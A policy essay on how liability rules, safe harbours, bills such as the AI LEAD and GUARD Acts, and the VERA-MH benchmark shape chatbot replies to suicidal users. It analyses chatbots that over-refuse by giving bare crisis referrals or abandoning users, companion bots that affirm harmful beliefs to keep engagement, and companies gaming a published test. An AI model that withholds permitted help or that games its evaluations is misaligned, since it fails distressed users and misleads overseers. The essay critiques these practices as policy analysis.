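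The comparison with emergency physicians is limited because a physician can't easily walk out when a patient says he wants to die, while a chatbot can give a crisis line number and decline to continue. Although OpenAI can't choose its users, it can decide which of their statements its chatbot responds to. Whether liability improves the chatbot's replies depends on whether courts treat that kind of withdrawal as safe.

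### The case for liability

Lawyers for the families start from the top row of the first table. A companion app makes money when people keep using it, and the people who use it longest may be those it harms most. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces several harms to commercial incentives and to training for engagement. The makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly trained it for engagement. One trait the paper describes is the lack of a natural end to a relationship with a chatbot. Some users of Replika, a companion app, report guilt and shame at the thought of deleting or neglecting their companion.

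Ordinary competition won't fix this, because the user likes the product. Knox and colleagues compare it to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Their paper doesn't test its hypotheses, but the leaked OpenAI strategy paper and the internal target for daily users suggest the incentive is real.

Checks other than liability are weak. Nobody licenses a general-purpose assistant or reviews it before launch, and the new state laws mostly require a protocol and a referral. A family can sue without waiting for an official to act, and can demand internal documents that no regulator has requested. Many users have told nobody else about their distress, so if a chatbot gives them bad replies, other people may not notice until someone dies.

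Supporters of liability can also fairly object that the invented example treats the careful reply's four harms as fixed. A company facing $5m in expected awards has a reason to spend money on reducing them. If it got them below 0.8, the careful reply would pay better than referral only. The audits suggest that much improvement is possible, since some models respond to scattered warning signs far better than others. On this view, liability produces bare referrals only until companies make careful replies safe enough.

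That is a strong argument for a company that can afford the research, but it depends on the company continuing to have difficult conversations while it learns. A company that only refers users elsewhere has fewer examples of careful replies to study. Under the example's figures, it would also lose money at each stage of resuming those conversations until it had nearly eliminated the harms.

### The case about lost support

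Critics of liability worry about users who may get no advice at all without AI. Amir and colleagues make this argument about people who can't afford a lawyer. They cite research suggesting that liability often causes over-deterrence, where companies give up activities whose benefits exceed their harms. Courts make this worse when they judge a company against its industry's customs, because anything new departs from custom. Amir and colleagues call this effect "anti-innovation bias," a term from earlier legal scholarship.

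For example, a company might train its model to ask users why they refuse a referral, which a suicide prevention trainer recommends but almost none of its competitors do. If a user died after such a conversation, the family's lawyer could use the competitors' practice as evidence against the company.

Doctors' behaviour gives this worry some support. A study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues, which Newswise also describes, found that states that adopted liability reforms such as damage caps had 3.3% more physicians three years later than they would otherwise have had, so liability had apparently kept some doctors away. A woman waiting four months for a therapist could similarly lose help if a company decides that helping her with a thought record isn't worth the risk.

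The comparison with legal services is limited, because a user who loses a small claim through bad advice can usually recover from it. Amir and colleagues think lawsuits also fail users, since technical proof is expensive and small firms can't pay, but they favour compulsory or voluntary insurance over immunity.

The critics' case also depends on careful replies helping users, but the closely supervised Therabot trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, and the evidence that general-purpose assistants help is largely users' own accounts. These gaps don't prove that nothing is lost when a chatbot withdraws, though it would also be wrong to assume that each withdrawal leads to deaths.

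Neither side's prediction fits current chatbots very well. Nearly all of them give a referral at once, as the example suggests, but most also ask about safety, and many go on talking. This may be because companies still expect awards to be rare, since none of the chatbot suicide suits described so far has ended in a verdict. Another possible reason is that a chatbot that only gives out phone numbers loses customers, including the large majority who were never at risk. Jurors might also blame a cold reply as readily as a warm one, which would make giving only a referral less safe than the example assumes.

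### Whether claims for failing to act would help

If the problem is that companies don't pay when they withhold help, an obvious remedy is to make them pay. But such losses are easy to overlook, as Knox and colleagues' definition of harm shows. They count a person as harmed if he is worse off than he would have been without the chatbot or with a more responsible design, but they explicitly exclude failures to benefit someone, so their catalogue would probably omit a user who needed a conversation and got a phone number.

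In the example, the careful reply averts ten serious harms and a referral-only reply averts three, leaving seven that the careful reply would have prevented. Suppose the families in those seven cases could sue for $5m each. Each percentage point in their chance of winning would add $350,000 to the company's expected costs. The referral-only reply would stop making money at about a 3% chance, and above roughly 11% it would be a worse choice for the company than the careful reply.

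But the careful reply still loses the company $3m at that point, and a company with only unprofitable options will leave if it can. It might exclude minors, as Character.AI did from open-ended chat, or close an app. Knox and colleagues list product shutdowns as a source of harm, because users lose a companion they have bonded with. OpenAI can't leave as easily, though it could try harder to keep distressed people out.

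Claims for failing to act work much better if the law also protects a careful reply. If courts awarded damages for only 5% of the harms caused by the careful reply, it would earn $1m, the same as referral only. Even a small risk of paying damages for withheld help would then make the careful reply more profitable than referral only.

In practice, courts would struggle to identify the seven families whose relatives a better reply would have saved. Anyone whose relative died after a chatbot offered only a referral could sue, including the relatives of people whom no reply would have saved, and each would have to prove that a better reply would probably have prevented the death. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival when a doctor's carelessness reduced it, which would suit these cases. But a California appeal court rejected that approach in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991),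 and most of the chatbot suits are in California.

The duty that courts would most likely impose is also too easy to satisfy. Like Justice Kaufman's proposal in *Nally* and the state companion laws, it would probably require little more than a referral. It would do some good, since chatbots often miss indirect signs of suicide risk and a company that ignored a suicidal message would be in breach. But a company could comply by answering with a phone number, so failure-to-act claims of this kind would give it no reason to do more.

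A stricter duty might push chatbot companies to intervene too often. Italian psychiatrists have something close to a general duty to prevent suicide, and many respond by recommending hospitalization for people who don't need it. The equivalent for a chatbot company would be more alerts to parents and calls to the police, most of them about people who were not in danger.

A claim for abandonment would more directly target chatbots that cut off users in crisis. Suppose a chatbot talks to a man every night for two months, invites him to confide in it, and then refuses to continue on the night he says he wants to die. His family could argue that the company had encouraged him to rely on the chatbot, and that cutting him off was a harmful act rather than a failure to help. If a court agreed, the company could not defend itself by saying it had no duty to rescue him. Doctors already face a similar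 claim if they drop a patient without arranging other care. An abandonment claim would help only users who had come to rely on a chatbot, though, and a company could try to avoid it by making the chatbot emotionally distant from the start.

Neither the Raines nor Charbel Habib makes that claim. In their complaints, both fault ChatGPT for continuing the conversation, so a company guided by the complaints has more reason to make its chatbot withdraw than to have it stay and ask what is wrong.

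## Proposed changes to liability and regulation

One proposal is to reduce companies' liability. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that companies afraid of lawsuits will push the 988 number even when no one has mentioned suicide, or end conversations. They want policymakers to consider liability shields like Section 230. They are right to worry about lost support. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 people said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. But with an unconditional shield, the invented company would go back to the companion-style reply. Other proposals would protect a company only if it did something in return.

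### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability, wholly or partly, if it meets stated conditions. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, has promoted one version. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that companies would volunteer for certification by an independent organisation, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. Certified companies would get some protection from lawsuits. A California bill of this kind, SB 813, stalled in 2025, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a revised version would follow in 2026.

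Suppose only the careful reply could meet the standard, and meeting it cut the chance of an award for each serious harm from 25% to 2%. The careful reply causes four such harms per 100,000 conversations, so expected awards would fall from $5m to $400,000 (4 harms × 2% × $5m per award). The company would keep $1.6m of its $2m revenue, compared with $1m if it only gave referrals, so it would choose the reply that is best for users.

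A weak standard would have a very different effect. In the last column of the table, a company qualifies if its chatbot's first reply after a user discloses suicidal thoughts contains a crisis referral.

| Reply | Payoff without a safe harbour | Payoff with a demanding standard | Payoff with a first-reply standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion-style | −$7m | −$7m | $6.8m |
| Engaged and careful | −$3m | $1.6m | $1.6m |
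| Referral only | $1m | $1m | $1m |

A companion-style chatbot could pass the first-reply test by giving the 988 number once, even if it then agrees for hours that the user is a burden. Almost every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited would already qualify. The weak standard would be worse for users than no safe harbour, because the company would switch from referral-only replies to companion-style ones, the most harmful of the three.

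ALEC's draft model law, the *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, is weaker still. ALEC circulates model bills among state legislators, and may not have adopted this one. The draft covers chatbots that a company clearly and frequently markets as therapy. A company that registers with the state and follows its own filed policy gets a complete defence against claims over the chatbot's design or output, except for fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The policy must state the chatbot's purposes and limits, explain how users can report problems, and describe how the company responds to an acute risk once it knows of one. The draft doesn't require companies to test the chatbot's replies, and a company that detects fewer suicidal users has fewer risks to respond to. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* notes that Utah's existing defence at least requires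 a licensed therapist's involvement.

Even a demanding safe harbour has a serious drawback. The reform would prevent more deaths, but the families of people harmed by a careful reply would receive far less compensation. In the example, a family's expected award drops from $1.25m to $100,000.

### What a useful standard would test

The research on current chatbots suggests four tests. The person with the cover letter can illustrate each of them.

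1. **Long conversations.** The user says everyone would be better off without them after weeks of chatting, not in the third message. A short test would miss safeguards that weaken over time.
2. **Indirect distress.** The user mentions sleeping badly, giving away a pet and seeing no point in the interview, each in a separate request for help. The chatbot should connect these remarks and ask about them.
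3. **Declined referrals.** The user refuses to call anyone. The test should check whether the chatbot asks what is stopping the user and keeps talking, not how often it repeats the referral.
4. **Needless interruption.** A crisis line number should count as a failure when the user only says that job hunting is killing them.

A chatbot should have to pass each test separately. If an assessor averaged the results, a chatbot that referred everyone could offset its needless interruptions with a perfect score for noticing danger.

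The standard could also work even if it were somewhat imperfect. In the example, a company unsure whether its companion-style chatbot would pass should choose that chatbot over the careful reply only if its chance of passing were above about 62%. The bigger danger is that companies learn exactly what the assessor checks.

### VERA-MH and who controls it

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and its backers are already offering it to lawmakers. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model plays 100 invented users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. A second model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no, to rate whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user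 to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

This is much better than checking the first reply. A chatbot that gave only a phone number would lose marks for failing to ask about the danger. Testing one provider's model costs around $220, so an assessor could repeat the test after every update. That matters because models change so fast that safety findings soon go out of date, as Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* points out.

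VERA-MH still leaves out much of what a legal standard would need. When the judging model finds no sign of risk, it stops scoring, so a chatbot could apparently give a crisis line number to all ten no-risk users without penalty. A thirty-turn test conversation is short compared with months of nightly conversations, and the test treats each conversation separately, so it can't show how a chatbot uses its memory of earlier ones. None of the five ratings specifically covers what happens after a user declines help. The test also excludes pop-ups and human reviewers, and leaving them out could make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

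Other tests could fill some of the gaps. Peart and colleagues' test covers indirect distress. Mock and colleagues developed criteria for teenagers over 11 rounds of clinical review and scoring. One criterion is whether a chatbot misrepresents its clinical authority. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares companion apps with general-purpose models across five stages of risk, including the move from thinking about suicide to planning it.

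The other difficulty is who controls VERA-MH. All of the paper's authors work for Spring Health, which sells mental health care to employers and health plans. The council that advises on the test formed in October 2025 "with support from Spring Health" (Spring Health, 2025). The company has also used the test on its own product. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the company's AI scored 76 out of 100 at first and 82 after improvements, ahead of general-purpose chatbots. That AI has a much narrower job, preparing members for a first therapy session, and it escalates any danger to a clinician who is available at all hours.

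In *Advancing Safer AI Standards for Children and Mental Health*, Wood, Spring Health's deputy general counsel, offers VERA-MH to senators as a model for disclosure rules. She acknowledges that the test covers only adults. A company can write a good test and also profit from it, and critics can check this one because its code is published. But if the test decided who could be sued, Spring Health would be helping to set the legal standard for its competitors.

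Publishing the test also makes it easier to game. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent verification, a company could train its model on the fixed set of invented users or report only its best run. A legislature that wanted to use VERA-MH should therefore assign the testing to a body that none of the tested companies funds directly. That body could write its own unpublished scenarios and run them on the app that customers use.

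### A professional standard for therapy apps

Another proposal is to judge an app that offers therapy as courts judge a therapist. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that when a person follows an AI system's advice, courts can borrow from the law of professional malpractice. The main evidence would be the conversation log, which shows what information the system had at each point and where it went wrong. Yao would instead apply strict product liability, among other doctrines, to a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm. California's Assembly Bill 316 already stops a company from defending itself against such claims merely by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

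ALEC has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that goes further. It would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider, with an advisory board and a "sandbox" for supervised trials.

A professional standard would help the woman who wants a thought record while she waits four months for a therapist. A competent therapist would ask what she meant about her children and, if she was safe, do the thought record with her. An app that gave her a phone number and stopped might fall below that standard, so the company would have a legal reason to do better. The research on doctors gives this some support, since the treatment they provided appeared to improve where states held them to a higher standard.

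But the company could avoid the standard by no longer calling its app therapy, just as it can avoid medical-device rules. If it kept the label, it could screen out suicidal users, as psychiatrists who fear lawsuits may do. Most people who use chatbots for their mental health use general-purpose assistants, which this proposal wouldn't cover.

### Pending legislation

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would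 also restrict unfair liability waivers, which matters for a company that relies on its terms of use.

Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, according to the National Law Review. They could sue over harm that happened before the law passed, which may be unfair because the company could not have known the rules. A bigger problem for distressed users is that the bill would make it easier to win damages for harm a chatbot causes but would not count a chatbot's help in the company's favor. On the invented figures, the bill would lead to careful replies only if courts accepted such replies as reasonable design.

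The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. Covington adds that these offences would apply only if the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it.

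A nervous company might have its chatbot avoid the subject of suicide with teenagers, even though asking a teenager whether she is suicidal is not soliciting self-harm. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups think the bill's language is too broad. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects more generally to age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. A ban makes more sense for romantic characters than for a chatbot when a 15-year-old has confided in nothing and no one else.

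Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act does not appear to have left committee. The GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, which is also when Durbin retires.

Congress has made more progress on broader packages. In June, the House passed its child-safety bill by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that many senators want (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August, a Senate committee approved a rival package that would make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer family accounts (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

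A new right to sue may be worth little if a company's terms require private arbitration. In November, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop such terms from applying when a minor is harmed online. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) quotes the law professor Myriam Gilles as saying that a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name only."

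Some state proposals use liability to enforce specific precautions. New York's S 5668 would make a company strictly liable if a minor harmed themselves after the company failed to follow required safety measures, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. The group opposes the bill's wide age restrictions. In Britain, general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Online Safety Act's narrow definitions, Peart and colleagues note. If Parliament closed that gap, companies would have to reduce content that promotes suicide, but that duty includes little guidance on how to support someone who is already thinking about it.

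### Staged approval for medical devices

In its discussion paper, the FDA raised the possibility of accepting less certainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Under this approach, a company might first release a therapy chatbot to a small group of adults with mild depression, while clinicians read a sample of the conversations. The FDA would allow a wider release only if the company showed that users were improving and that the chatbot rarely failed to recognize when a user was suicidal.

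Germany already does something similar with insurance coverage. Since 2020, its public insurers have covered some health apps provisionally, usually for a year, while the makers gather evidence of benefit. Some apps later lost coverage because their makers couldn't provide that evidence.

This route would reward companies for replies that help people get better, which no liability rule does directly. It could also have helped a company like Woebot Health. But the first users would bear risks that a full trial might have revealed, and a regulator may find it hard to withdraw an app that thousands of patients rely on. Companies that say they don't offer treatment would still have no reason to apply.

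### No-fault compensation

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Its money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness. If they suffer an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. It pays $250,000 for a death. In exchange, manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that claimants cannot sue them over a vaccine's design.

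A similar fund for chatbots would give families money without years of litigation, and companies would have less reason to avoid distressed users. However, nobody could write an equivalent of the official list, because suicide usually has several causes and leaves no sign that a chatbot was one of them. Belli and colleagues cite more than 48,000 suicides in the United States in 2024. If a quarter of those people had recently used a chatbot, and the fund paid $250,000 for each death without requiring proof of causation, it would cost about $3bn a year. Requiring proof would bring back much of the litigation the fund was meant to replace.

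A flat tax would also give companies no reason to improve, because they would pay the same rate whether their chatbot was dangerous or careful. Charging $250,000 for each harm a chatbot caused would not be enough either, because in the example the companion-style reply would still earn $5m, compared with $1m for each of the other two.

A fund would work better alongside a demanding safe harbour. Certified companies could pay each harmed family a fixed sum without a trial. The safe harbour makes the careful reply $600,000 more profitable than a bare referral, so the company could pay each of the four families up to $150,000 before the bare referral became more profitable again. That is a small sum for a death, and anything more would have to come from taxpayers or a levy on all chatbot companies.

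### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would cover damages that small companies cannot pay. Amir and colleagues propose a model for AI legal services in which the insurer monitors each system against set risk thresholds, charges less for systems that perform well, and pays users predetermined amounts. This spreads the cost of rare disasters across all users, most of whom get good service.

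If the invented company had to buy insurance that covered its expected awards, premiums for the companion-style reply would be at least $15m against $8m in revenue, so even a company with few assets would have to give that reply up. The careful reply would also lose money, because its premium would be at least $5m, more than twice the revenue from that reply. The company would choose referral only, because its insurance would cover harm the chatbot causes but not harm from withholding help.

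The other obstacle is the availability of insurance. Some insurers now exclude generative AI, so a requirement to buy cover could close small apps that no insurer would accept, including good ones. A trustworthy clinical test would give the remaining insurers a better basis for setting premiums than whether an app provides a list of crisis lines.

### Reporting outcomes and incidents

The *SAFE KIDS Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits of some AI systems used by children. A broader scheme could require companies to report serious incidents to an independent body and give it a sample of real conversations, with names removed. VERA-MH's scoring step already works on existing conversations as well as simulated ones.

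The most useful reports would cover what happened after the chatbot replied. A company could report how many users said they would contact someone, how many left as soon as they saw a crisis line number, and how many said they felt safer when the app asked a day later. California's planned count of referrals measures none of this. A company would find it harder to call bare referrals safe if its own figures showed users leaving after them.

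Chatbot companies would fear that their safety reports would give plaintiffs evidence. Aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the regulator, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule could keep a chatbot company's reports out of court while leaving the original conversations available to families who sue.

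Privacy is harder to protect, because a detailed account of someone's marriage can identify them even after their name is removed. The results would also be incomplete, because users who have died can't answer follow-up questions, and a company often won't know about a death unless the family contacts it.

### The proposals compared

The table gives the likely effect of each proposal compared with current American law. The entries are judgements, since no one has tried most of these ideas on chatbots.

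| Proposal | Harm the chatbot causes | Help it withholds | Compensation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour with a demanding test | Falls | Falls | Much lower for most families | Improves |
| Safe harbour with a first-reply test | Rises | Little change | Much lower | Little change |
| Professional standard | Falls in therapy apps | Falls in therapy apps | Easier to win from therapy apps | Some apps drop therapy |
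| AI LEAD Act | Falls | May rise | Easier to win | May narrow |
| GUARD Act | Falls for minors | Rises for minors | Little change | Minors lose companions |
| Staged device approval | Falls in approved products | May fall | Little change | Treatment apps arrive sooner |
| No-fault fund alone | May rise | May fall | Faster and wider, but smaller | Little change |
| Compulsory insurance | Falls at small companies | May rise | More certain | Some small apps close |
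| Outcome reporting | Falls if someone acts on it | Becomes visible | Little change | Little change |

A safe harbour with a demanding test looks best for users, but it assumes that people who use high-scoring chatbots come to less harm than people who use low-scoring ones. No study described here shows this. A legislature could grant the protection for three years, after which ALEC's draft would require a review, and renew it only if reported outcomes showed that higher scores predicted less harm.
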